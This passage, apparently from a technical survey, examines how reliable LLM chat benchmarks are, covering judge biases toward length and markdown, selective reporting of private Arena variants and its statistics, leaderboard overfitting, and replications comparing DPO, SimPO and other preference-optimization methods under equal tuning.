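AlpacaEval agreed less closely with the Arena in later comparisons, which used stronger models. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), the Arena-Hard paper, reports a correlation of 0.88 for the length-controlled win rate over 20 of the Arena's top models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) used 23 models and an Arena ranking adjusted for style. The correlation was 0.76 for the raw win rate and 0.75 for the length-controlled one, so controlling for length no longer helped. Arena-Hard reached 0.91. Both papers were promoting their own benchmarks, but they compared AlpacaEval with human votes.

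Liu and colleagues report all the scores, so the analysis that Deutsch and colleagues did for ROUGE can be repeated for AlpacaEval. Leaving out one exact tie, 45 pairs of models have length-controlled win rates that differ by no more than 3 points. The Arena and AlpacaEval put 22 of these pairs in the same order and 23 in the opposite order, which is about what chance would produce. Among the 135 pairs that are more than 10 points apart and not tied in the Arena, the order is the same in 125.

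These pairs aren't independent, since each model appears in several, and most compare models from different companies. Two versions of the same Llama model could be easier to compare because they differ less in style, or harder because the true difference between them is probably smaller. Either way, the count rules out using the 0.98 as evidence that a 3-point gap will match human preference.

Comparisons between versions of a single model matter most here, and Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) provide a limited test in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO nine times, using three learning rates and three values of $\beta$, and ranked the nine results on four chat benchmarks. Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and an Elo rating agreed closely, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.95. Length-controlled AlpacaEval had correlations of −0.28, −0.42 and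 −0.17 with them, so if anything it tended to rank versions higher when the others ranked them lower.

This evidence has limits. A language model judged all four benchmarks, including the Elo rating, so the three that agree could be wrong together. The judge in the main results was an open Qwen model instead of GPT-4 Turbo. The sample of nine is also small. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) puts the standard error of a rank correlation over fifteen unrelated scores at about 0.27. For nine it would be about 0.35, so even −0.42 is compatible with no relationship, though it is much harder to reconcile with a true correlation of 0.9. On two smaller Llama models, AlpacaEval agreed with the other benchmarks, with correlations of 0.60 to 0.95.

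Mahadik and colleagues suspect the cause is AlpacaEval's use of a single-token verdict with no written reasoning, but they didn't test this. The length correction could also be the cause, if the nine versions wrote answers of different lengths and the other benchmarks favored longer ones.

### Lists, headings and tone

Correcting for length does not correct for other features that make an answer look good. Dubois and colleagues also identify biases toward lists and toward the judge model's own output, and note that their regression could include terms for such features.

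Chatbot Arena did this for its human votes in August 2024, under the name style control. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added four features to the regression behind the ratings: the length of the answer in tokens and its numbers of markdown headings, bold passages and lists. (Markdown is the simple notation that chat programs turn into formatted text.) For length, the feature starts from the relative difference

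$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

so that 20 extra tokens count for a lot between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, where the value is 0.33, and for almost nothing between 500 and 520, where it is 0.02. Each feature gets one coefficient for all models, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each.

Length was the dominant factor for human voters too, and formatting had a much smaller effect. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The Arena later extended the method to emoji and emotional tone, as LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes.

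All these adjustments rely on observational data, in which an answer's length and quality can have a common cause. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that works through the steps of a reasoning question, which makes its answer both longer and more likely to be right. The regression may then attribute to length an improvement that came from the reasoning. Researchers could avoid this problem with a randomized experiment that varies the style and holds the content fixed.

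Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran a small test of markdown bias on five newer judges. Each of 50 pairs presented the same content in markdown and in plain prose. A judge's score was the share of its verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so a neutral judge would score 0 and the maximum was 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.76, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.72, Claude Sonnet 4 0.68 and Llama 3.3 70B 0.40. GPT-4o was nearly neutral at 0.10. On 30 of the pairs, two people chose the markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the four biased judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

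The same judges differed in their length preferences. Given a padded answer almost three times as long as the original, Llama and the two Gemini models tended to choose the longer one, GPT-4o had no clear preference, and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter one. Switching judges may therefore reverse a benchmark's length bias, and may make its formatting bias the larger of the two. The exact scores are rough because there were only two human annotators and 50 pairs per test. They may also depend on the test material. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) cautions that a judge's measured preference for bullet points varies with the length of the bulleted text.

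AlpacaEval's published length correction has no term for formatting. When SimPO's answer groups advice under headings and DPO's answer is a single numbered list, adjusting for length doesn't remove that difference. Length control also doesn't guarantee that an answer responds to its prompt. Researchers showed in 2024 that giving the same irrelevant answer to every prompt could earn top scores on AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard and MT-Bench.

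## Chatbot Arena and private testing: reporting the best of many variants

A company can raise its Chatbot Arena rating without making any model better by entering many variants of a model under invented names and publishing only the one with the highest rating. This is possible even though people do the judging and the prompts change every day, which should make Chatbot Arena harder to game than AlpacaEval. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that a few large companies had the opportunity to do this and others did not. Researchers who try ten hyperparameter settings on AlpacaEval and report only the best one do the same thing on a smaller scale.

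### Private tests before a release

LMSYS (2024), the group that ran the Arena at the time, published its rules for testing unreleased models in March 2024. A company could enter one under an anonymous label. Once enough visitors had voted, LMSYS told the company the rating in private, shared up to 20% of the votes, and took the model off the site. The company could also withdraw the model earlier. The public leaderboard listed only released models, so a bad result in a private test was not published.

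These rules didn't mention entering several variants at once. Singh and colleagues call the practice an unstated policy that only some companies knew about, and they found no private tests by academic laboratories. The site's operators, who now use the name Arena, replied that the policy had been public for a year and that any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. But they also promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants, which suggests the old wording was unclear.

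Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The published records leave out private tests, so they also ran a script that collected 5,864 Arena conversations between January and March 2025, asking each anonymous model who it was and who had trained it. From the answers, they attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. Meta's 27 all appeared in the month before it released Llama 4. Meta had another 16 on the Arena's separate leaderboard for images, for a total of 43.

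Models sometimes misidentify their maker, so these counts are approximate. Another 14 private models remained unidentified. The operators disputed several numbers in the paper, but not the count of 27 for Meta. The NeurIPS conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion* keeps that number but attributes it only to "one provider".

Both sides had an interest in the outcome. Eight of the thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and the operators were defending their own site.

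### Why the highest score is too high

If a company enters ten equally good variants, the one with the highest rating was probably lucky, so its rating overstates how good it is.

To see why this always happens, let $F(x)$ be the probability that one measured score is at most $x$. The highest of $N$ independent scores is at most $x$ only if all $N$ of them are, which has probability $F(x)^N$. Singh and colleagues show that the average excess of the highest score over a single one is

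$$\mathbb{E}[\max] - \mathbb{E}[\text{single}] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(x) - F(x)^N\big)\, dx$$

A number between 0 and 1 gets smaller when you raise it to a power, so the excess is positive whenever the scores vary.

If the errors follow a bell curve, the excess is a fixed number of standard errors for each $N$. The table converts this excess into Arena rating points and AlpacaEval 2 points. The Arena figures are based on an assumed 3,000 votes per variant, which gives a model that wins half of them a standard error of 0.9 points of win rate, or about 6.3 rating points. The AlpacaEval 2 figures use the standard error of 1.4 points from the SimPO comparison.

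| Variants tried | Excess in standard errors | Arena | AlpacaEval 2, independent errors | AlpacaEval 2, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 7 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 12 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

Testing five variants produces more than half the excess that testing fifty would. If Meta's 27 variants were equally good, the expected excess would be about 13 rating points with 3,000 votes each, or 22 points with 1,000 votes each. A 13-point lead corresponds to winning about 52% of direct comparisons.

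### Fifty points or eleven?

Singh and colleagues simulated a company whose variants have an average rating of 1200. In the main text, testing 20 variants raises the best rating by about 50 points. A summary box in the same paper gives a gain of about 100 points for only 10 variants, which is inconsistent with the main text.

The operators replied in a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that the simulation drew numbers from a bell curve and that the width Singh and colleagues chose for the curve determined the result. The operators' own simulation started from real Arena data and gave a rise of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This is plausible, because the table gives 14 points and ties would lower that figure by counting as half a win and so reducing the scatter. The current version of the paper describes simulated votes with ratings fitted to them, so Singh and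 colleagues may have revised the simulation after the criticism and left the old figure of 100 in the box.

The remaining gap between 50 and 11 has a simple explanation. A rise of 50 points from 20 variants requires their scores to have a standard deviation of 27 points, over four times what chance produces with 3,000 votes. The simulated variants must therefore differ in how much voters really like them. If $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true ratings and $e$ is the standard error of each measurement, the share of the winner's lead that comes from luck is on average

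$$\frac{e^2}{\tau^2 + e^2}$$

With $e = 6.3$ and a total standard deviation of 27, this share is about 6%, so 3 of the 50 points would disappear if new voters judged the winning variant. The other 47 points come from finding the variant that Arena voters like best, which the operators consider acceptable because "helping select the best model is part of a benchmark's job".

The operators are right that luck explains little of a 50-point rise. But Singh and colleagues also object that the practice is unfair, and this objection doesn't depend on luck. In another simulation, a company whose models were weaker on average overtook a stronger rival because it could choose among several variants while the rival entered only one. Leaderboard readers would then wrongly conclude that the first company trains better models.

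### Two entries of the same model

Singh and colleagues also tested the effect on the real site. In March 2025 they entered Cohere's Aya Vision 8B twice without telling the operators that the two entries were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

The operators objected that the confidence intervals overlap, so the scores don't differ by more than expected noise. They are right. Each rating has a standard error of about 11 points, so the 17-point gap has a z-score of 1.1, which is consistent with two identical models. But someone who published only the higher score would still have gained four places without having a better model. Picking the higher of two such scores adds 6 points on average.

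A second test used two different versions of Aya Vision 32B, both candidates for release. They scored 1097 and 1059, and nine other models scored between them. That gap has a z-score of about 2.2, so the versions may really differ. But Singh and colleagues describe the two scores as the extremes of what they observed, which makes a large gap more likely to arise by chance.

### Fresh votes after release

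The operators' main defense against lucky scores is that the Arena keeps collecting votes. A variant that was lucky in testing won't keep being lucky, so its rating drifts back toward the true value.

How quickly new votes correct a variant's inflated score depends on whether the site keeps the old votes. Before the dispute, the site could list a privately tested model after 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing, so the votes that had made a variant look best also counted toward its published score. Suppose the score is 11 points too high after 3,000 votes and the site keeps those votes. Another 2,000 votes would reduce the excess to 6.6 points, and 27,000 more would reduce it to about 1. Discarding the old votes would remove the excess immediately, but the confidence interval would be wider for the first few weeks.

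In their reply, the operators promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, they would mark the released model's score as "provisional" until it had received 2,000 fresh votes after release. By December 2025 the site, then called LMArena, had a similar policy of marking any privately tested model's score as "preliminary" until it had enough fresh votes, regardless of the number of variants tested. The mark warns readers, but the policy leaves open whether the old votes still count once the mark is removed.

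Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every tested variant's score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three at a time. With three equally good variants and 3,000 votes each, the highest score would exceed the variants' true score by about 5 points on average. The policy in force in October 2026, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, adopts neither proposal. It explicitly lets developers test as many variants as the system can handle and doesn't require the number to be published. Well before then, LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* had reported more than 300 private tests, alongside more than 400 public models.

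### Ten variants on AlpacaEval

On the Arena, two variants get different prompts from different visitors, so their errors are nearly independent. On AlpacaEval 2, they answer the same 805 prompts, so they share part of their error, and that part can't affect which variant comes first. If two variants' errors have correlation $r$, the unshared part, which can affect the order, has a standard deviation of $\text{SE}\sqrt{1-r}$.

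If ten equally good variants each have a standard error of 1.4 points and their errors are independent, the best score is too high by $1.54 \times 1.4$, or about 2.2 points, on average. At a correlation of 0.5, the false gain is $1.54 \times 1.4 \times \sqrt{0.5}$, or about 1.5 points. A false gain this large could explain much of AlphaDPO's lead over the best older method.

A significance test on the winner doesn't correct for this. Suppose the best of the ten is compared in a paired test with an older method that is equally good but was tried only once. At a correlation of 0.5, the new method will appear significantly better about 14% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a single variant chosen beforehand.

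Researchers can easily reach ten variants. Three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and two checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training) make 18 combinations. If the researchers score all 18 on the 805 prompts and report the best, the expected false gain is 1.8 points at a correlation of 0.5. Two checkpoints from one training run are nearly the same model, so their scores probably correlate more strongly. At a correlation of 0.8, the expected false gain would be 1.1 points. Trying a second version of the loss would double the number of combinations to 36.

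Hyperparameters usually affect the true win rate, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Suppose the ten variants' true win rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, about the same as the chance variation specific to each variant at a correlation of 0.5. The best measured score will then be about 2.2 points above the variants' average. Half of that lead is a real gain from tuning, and half would disappear on new prompts. If the older method gets the same number of tries of the same kind, its best score is inflated by about as much, so the gap between the two methods stays fair on average.

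Choosing a different setting for each benchmark, as AlphaDPO required for its best results, makes the problem worse. The two benchmarks may reward different settings, but even equally good variants would tend to rank differently on two lists of prompts. Reporting the best setting for each benchmark therefore adds a false gain to both scores, and it's possible that no single trained model achieved both.

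### Luck and adaptation to the benchmark

Developers can overfit a benchmark by picking the highest of several scores. A model can also overfit by learning to do what the benchmark's prompts or judges reward, even if people don't want that behavior elsewhere. Researchers can distinguish the two by taking new measurements.

| Source of the gain | New prompts or votes from the same source | Prompts and judges from elsewhere |
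|---|---|---|
| Lucky score | disappears | disappears |
| Adaptation to the benchmark | remains | shrinks or disappears |
| Better answers in general | remains | remains |

Llama 4 is the best-known example of adaptation on the Arena. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta's experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick ranked second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro. The version Meta then released to the public did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that Arena visitors had seen. In a statement quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), the Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that the Arena version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

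Fresh votes would not have exposed this, because new visitors would have liked the emoji too. The experimental model's rating may have been accurate for that model, but it misled people because they took it for the rating of the model they could download. Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), requires developers whose models are scored before general release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one they will release. Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two turn out to differ.

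People disagree about whether adapting models to Arena voters is bad. The Decoder quotes the operators as saying that if testing helps models "optimize for millions of people's preferences, that's a positive thing". This is reasonable if Arena voters want what other users want, but Singh and colleagues give reasons to doubt that they do. The site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which rules out long documents, and its visitors are disproportionately software developers. In one released sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mention Star Trek and none mentions Chaucer.

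### Training on Arena data

To measure how much a developer could gain from access to the Arena's data, Singh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model three times, varying the share of training examples from Arena conversations but keeping the number of steps the same. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, which come from Arena users. The researchers also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge.

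| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate rises by 26.4 percentage points, which the abstract presents as a relative gain of 112%. With 500 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is at most 2.2 points, so luck in the choice of prompts can't explain the rise. The three models were also planned in advance, so nobody picked the best of many variants.

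The operators objected that Arena-Hard uses a fixed list of prompts and a language model as judge, and that the result doesn't show a 112% gain on the Arena itself. Both points are correct, although Arena-Hard's makers designed it to predict Arena rankings.

It is harder to tell whether the gain is overfitting. Singh and colleagues think it is because accuracy on MMLU didn't rise, but a model can become much better at answering users without learning any new facts, and its MMLU score would hardly change. A better test would use a third set of chat prompts, from users who never visit the Arena. If the win rate rose there too, the Arena data would simply be good training data. Without such a test, the experiment shows only that training on prompts from one source greatly improves scores on prompts from that source.

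Repeated prompts are a more direct reason for concern, because a developer that sees more of this month's prompts has an advantage next month. Of the Arena prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% were repeated word for word in January. Private variants also collect prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, based on how many comparisons their models took part in. In July 2025 the operators strengthened their filter for repeated prompts. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025), the filter limits the number of copies of the most frequent prompts and removes about 10% of all votes.

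### Separate prompts for tuning

Researchers can avoid the false gain from tuning by choosing the best variant on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another. The winner's luck on the first set doesn't carry over to the second, so the reported score is fair no matter how many variants they tried.

It is better to tune on other prompts and keep all 805 AlpacaEval prompts for the final test than to split the 805 in half. Splitting them raises the standard error of a paired difference from 1.4 points to about 2.0, and the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect from 3.9 points to 5.5. The judge costs the same per prompt, so most of the extra work is finding several hundred prompts that resemble the benchmark's. If they differ too much, tuning on them will favor the wrong settings.

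Researchers who have already scored every variant on all 805 prompts can still reduce the bias from reporting the best one. They can pick the best variant on one half of the prompts, score it on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores. This requires no new judgments. The average describes the method after tuning rather than any one model, because the best variant may differ between the halves.

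The second set is a valid test only as long as nobody uses it to make decisions about the model. A researcher who sees a disappointing final score, changes the learning rate and tries again is tuning on the test prompts. Separate prompts also can't reveal that a model has adapted to the judge if the same judge scores both sets. If the judge favors long answers, for example, a model that has learned to write them will have a higher win rate on both.

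### A fresh run of the winner

Testing the chosen variant again takes less work, but it removes luck only from the parts of the test that are new. If the model writes new answers to the same 805 prompts, luck in the first set of answers no longer affects the score, but the prompts may still happen to suit this variant. Only new prompts remove that second source of luck, and the Arena gets them with every new vote.

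Neither step removes luck in training. A model that is a little better only because of its seed will keep its lead on new prompts, but the next person who trains a model with the same method won't get that lead. Researchers who claim a better method therefore need to retrain the chosen variant with new seeds and report the average. This check takes the most computing time because each run repeats the full training.

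### Publishing the number of variants

Developers can disclose how many variants they tested with almost no effort. A reader who knows that a score is the best of ten can compare the reported gain with the 1.5 points expected from luck alone. Readers also need the number of variants to correct for multiple significance tests.

The number of variants isn't enough to estimate the false gain, which also depends on how strongly the variants' errors correlate. Variants are also hard to count accurately, because researchers may forget a run they stopped early or not regard a quick look at an intermediate checkpoint as a test. Publishing the scores of all variants is more useful. If ten scores have a standard deviation of about 1 point, chance can explain all the differences between them at a correlation of 0.5, so the scores don't show that the winner is better than the others. Companies have reason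 to resist publishing them, because it would reveal their failures and perhaps their plans.

### A leaderboard with limited feedback

In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed a solution for machine learning competitions, in which teams submit predictions repeatedly and see their score each time. They began with an attack that shows how much these scores can reveal about the hidden labels. Suppose a team must predict 4,000 hidden yes-or-no labels. It submits 1,000 random lists of answers, keeps those that scored above 50%, and combines them by majority vote on each label. Each list it kept is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The combined list should be right on about 61% of the 4,000 labels, but only about half the time on any others.

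The host of such a competition can reduce overfitting by giving teams less feedback on their scores. Under the Ladder, a team gets a new score only if its submission beats its previous best by more than a set margin. Otherwise, the team sees its old score again. In the version without a preset margin, the submission must improve on the previous best by one paired standard error. This hides small chance improvements, so the team can't accumulate them.

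With $k$ submissions and $n$ labels, the attack can raise an ordinary leaderboard's error in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which hardly changes as $k$ rises. When they replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, the Ladder produced almost the same ranking as the original system, with a few neighbors in the top ten changing places, so it would have done little harm to honest teams.

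The Ladder doesn't remove the simpler excess that comes from picking the best of several scores. Blum and Hardt also proved that no leaderboard can guarantee an error below the order of $\sqrt{\log k / n}$, even if teams fix all their submissions in advance. The expected excess of the highest score grows at the same rate. Separate prompts would therefore help more than a Ladder for ten equally good variants on AlpacaEval.

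The margin also hides real improvements. On AlpacaEval 2, one paired standard error is about 1.4 points, so a researcher would often miss a change that truly adds 1 point. The method also needs a host who controls access to the scores. AlpacaEval has none, because its prompts are public and anyone with access to a judge can score a model as often as they like. Even with a host, a company that enters 27 variants under 27 names weakens the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the test data needed for a given accuracy grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

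## Repeating the comparisons with equal tuning

Testing the same models on new prompts can show whether a score was lucky, but it doesn't correct for unequal tuning. If researchers search carefully for a new method's best settings but train the older method with a poor learning rate, the older method's model really is worse and will tend to lose on any set of prompts. To find out whether the new method is better, someone has to train both again and tune them with the same care.

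### SimPO and DPO in other hands

Gupta and colleagues retrained SimPO and DPO as baselines for AlphaPO, their variant of SimPO. They built new training pairs from UltraFeedback prompts in the same way as Meng and colleagues, with either PairRM or the stronger ArmoRM as the ranking model. The table gives SimPO's lead over DPO, in points, in both studies.

| Model and ranking model | Length-controlled, Meng | Length-controlled, Gupta | Raw, Meng | Raw, Gupta | Arena-Hard, Gupta |
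|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, PairRM | 4.4 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 | −1.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, PairRM | 5.3 | 7.8 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, ArmoRM | 5.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.9 | – |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct, ArmoRM | – | 5.9 | – | 1.6 | −1.7 |

(One Arena-Hard cell is empty because the AlphaPO paper gives two different scores for DPO in that set-up, 35.5% and 33.4%. SimPO scored 35.4%.)

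SimPO keeps its length-controlled lead in all four rows. In the first row, though, it leads by 42.1% to 39.2%, a smaller gap than in the original, and the other two measures don't support that lead. The raw win rates are practically equal, and DPO is ahead on Arena-Hard by 34.1% to 32.8%, though the intervals largely overlap.

The length-controlled gaps of 2.9 and 4.4 points are compatible, since each could easily be off by 1.5 to 2 points, so this isn't a failed replication. The measures disagree because of answer length. On Llama 3 with PairRM, SimPO's answers averaged 1,759 characters and DPO's 1,885, so the length correction helps SimPO. On Mistral, SimPO's answers were longer, so the correction shrinks its lead.

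But Gupta and colleagues took DPO's learning rate and $\beta$ from the settings Meng and colleagues published. Their rerun is good evidence that the original result holds with new training pairs and new runs, but it can't show whether those settings were good for DPO.

In a second rerun, Pang and colleagues re-evaluated the Llama 3 8B Base models that Meng and colleagues had released, and the order of DPO and SimPO reversed. Meng and colleagues had reported length-controlled win rates of 18.2% for DPO and 22.0% for SimPO, while Pang and colleagues report 9.4% and 6.9%. Both evaluated the same trained models, so the reversal can't come from training.

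DPO's raw win rate hardly changed, from 15.5% in the original to 16.8% in the re-evaluation. The length correction raised it by 2.7 points in the original and lowered it by 7.4 points in the re-evaluation. The same model therefore probably wrote much longer answers the second time, perhaps because of a different prompt format or length limit. A different judge could also have contributed. Either way, the reversal is not evidence about which method trains better models.

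### Twenty tries against two

Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) say in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* that researchers commonly compare the best version of a new method, found by a hyperparameter search, with an older method at fixed default settings.

Suppose two methods are equally good. With either one, the true win rate averages 40% across randomly chosen settings, with a standard deviation of 3 points. Each measured score also has a random error of 1 point. Researchers try 20 settings of their new method and 2 of the old one, and report the best score for each.

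The measured scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}$, or about 3.2 points. If they follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 2 is 0.56 above it. The new method therefore scores about 45.9% and the old one 41.8%, a gain of 4.1 points even though the two methods are equally good.

This gain would pass most of the checks that catch a lucky score. The 4.1-point gap has a standard error of 1.4 points, which gives a z-score of 2.9. If the researchers tested the two winning models on new prompts, the gap would shrink only to 3.7 points, because luck accounts for just 0.4. One model is better than the other, but the researchers would be wrong to credit the method. The gap falls to 2.2 points when the old method gets 5 tries instead of 2, to 1.0 with 10 tries, and to zero with 20.

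Meng and colleagues allowed 48 combinations of settings for SimPO and 12 for DPO. Under the same assumptions, this wider search alone would give SimPO a lead of about 1.9 points. The true figure is probably lower, because neighboring settings on a grid produce similar models and so add less than independent tries would. It is still a noticeable share of SimPO's length-controlled lead of 3.8 to 6.4 points.

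A variant of an older method can also benefit from further tuning of the settings they share. AlphaPO has one more hyperparameter than SimPO, called $\alpha$, and becomes SimPO as $\alpha$ approaches zero. Gupta and colleagues suggest starting from SimPO's best settings and changing one at a time. On Llama 3 with PairRM, their final version uses $\alpha = 0.25$, but it also raises the margin from SimPO's 0.55 times $\beta$ to 1.0 times $\beta$. Their results table has no SimPO run with the larger margin, so some of AlphaPO's 3.3-point lead may come from a margin that SimPO could have used too.

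### Eight methods with the same search

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues made the most thorough attempt at a fair comparison in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (ICML 2026). For each model size, they first taught a pretrained model to chat by supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to reproduce example answers. Starting from that model, they then trained with each of eight preference-optimization methods on UltraFeedback. For most methods, they tried at least six values of $\beta$ and three or four learning rates. The table shows length-controlled win rates for Llama 3.1 8B, first for each method's best run and then averaged over its best three.

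| Method | Type of loss | Best run | Average of best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | pairwise | 28.3 | 25.7 |
| IPO | pairwise | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| SimPO | pairwise | 27.7 | 27.0 |
| DPO | pairwise | 26.8 | 26.2 |
| NCA | pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 23.2 | 22.8 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 23.2 | 22.5 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 20.8 | 20.3 |

SimPO leads DPO by 0.8 points here. In the most similar set-up that Meng and colleagues tested, Llama 3 8B Base, it led by 3.8 points. On the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, DPO scores 11.4% and SimPO 10.6%.

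The order within the top four means little. ORPO has the best single run, but its second and third runs average 24.4%, so it falls to fourth place when three runs are counted. A paper that proposed ORPO and reported only its best run could have used these results to claim the state of the art.

On the 8B model, Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO with 7 runs, compared with 18 for DPO. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for SimPO but only one learning rate and one ratio of margin to $\beta$, because Meng and colleagues had already tuned it on the same data at the same scale. A wider search might have raised SimPO's score.

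SimPO got a wide hyperparameter search on Mistral 7B and had the best Arena-Hard score of all eight methods, 22.3%. IPO scored 15.9%, and the two confidence intervals are far apart. But on AlpacaEval 2, IPO led 24.5% to 23.1%. So even with generous tuning, which of two good methods scores higher can depend on the benchmark.

Gorbatovski and colleagues also report an error for each length-controlled win rate, which the SimPO and AlphaPO papers do not. Several of the errors for Mistral are between 0.06 and 0.15 points, which is too small to be believable with 805 prompts. On the 8B model the error is about 0.8 points for most methods, compared with about 1.2 for the raw win rates. If these errors were right, the length-controlled rate would be the more precise of the two. But the calculation may capture only how much the regression's predictions vary from prompt to prompt, and not the uncertainty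 in the regression itself. Until someone checks this with a bootstrap, it would be unwise to use these errors in a significance test.

### The choices that made a difference

Three design choices mattered more than which method was used. The first is whether supervised fine-tuning gets its own stage. In its original form, ORPO combines supervised fine-tuning with preference optimization in one step. This version reached a length-controlled win rate of 14.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 23.4% for DPO in the same experiment. With a separate supervised stage and no supervised term in its loss, ORPO reached 24.1%. Poor tuning doesn't explain the one-step version's low score, because its search covered three learning rates, four weights for the preference term, and one or two passes through the data.

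Researchers who compared one-step ORPO with two-step DPO would have found a gain of 8.6 points for DPO and might have credited DPO's loss function. The supervised stage can be short, since the methods reached at least 95% of their full-data score with only 5% to 10% of the supervised data.

The second choice is the scale parameter $\beta$. ORPO and ASFT originally had none, which is equivalent to fixing it at 1. Adding and tuning $\beta$ raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On a task of summarizing Reddit posts, it raised ASFT's win rate against reference summaries from 43.8% to 87.2%. Without $\beta$, ASFT would have appeared far worse on this task than the seven other methods, which all won more than 90% of comparisons.

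The third choice is between pairwise and pointwise losses. Write $r_w$ and $r_l$ for the scores that a method gives to the better and the worse answer. In DPO, for example, the score is $\log \rho$, the log of the ratio between the trained model's probability and the frozen copy's. A pairwise loss uses only the difference between the scores, while a pointwise loss judges each score separately:

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta (r_w - r_l)\big)$$

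$$L_{\text{point}} = -\log \sigma(\beta r_w) - \log \sigma(-\beta r_l)$$

(The eight methods use several versions of these formulas. IPO, for instance, squares the distance between the score difference and a target.)

With $\beta = 1$ and scores of 3 for the better answer and 1 for the worse one, the pairwise loss is 0.13 and the pointwise loss is 1.36. If both scores drop by 2, to 1 and −1, the gap between them stays the same, so the pairwise loss stays at 0.13, but the pointwise loss falls to 0.63. Pointwise training can therefore move both scores up or down together, even when the model already ranks the answers correctly.

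Gorbatovski and colleagues think this wasted effort explains why pointwise methods did worse on the 8B model. If so, the gap should disappear when a task is so easy that the model has capacity to spare, or so hard that it can't learn much either way. Their results fit this pattern. The two groups did about equally well on the easy summarization task, and on the 3B model their average length-controlled win rates differ by only 0.5 points. In a simulation with tiny neural networks, the gap was also clearest at intermediate sizes. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it to explain results they already had.

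The gap itself is well supported. On the 8B model, pairwise methods lead by an average of 5.1 points in length-controlled win rate, and all four beat all four pointwise methods. There are 70 ways to split eight methods into two groups of four. If the type of loss made no difference, each split would be equally likely, and only one puts the top four methods in the pairwise group, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. This assumes that the researchers chose the split before seeing the scores, and they also considered grouping the methods by how each calculates $r$. But the same complete separation appeared on Mistral 7B and on math problems with Qwen 2.5 14B, which were scored without an LLM judge, so luck with the 805 prompts can't explain it.

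SimPO, DPO, AlphaPO and AlphaDPO are all pairwise methods, so most of the competing claims about AlpacaEval gains don't involve the robust difference found in this study.

### Similar peaks, but not equally easy to reach

A method's best score doesn't show how many tries a researcher will need to reach it. Ahrabian and colleagues studied this by training Phi-3 Medium, a Microsoft model, with DPO, SimPO and LN-DPO, a version of DPO that normalizes for answer length. They trained on one set of safety and helpfulness data and tested on prompts from another. A reward model scored the answers, so the results aren't directly comparable with AlpacaEval win rates.

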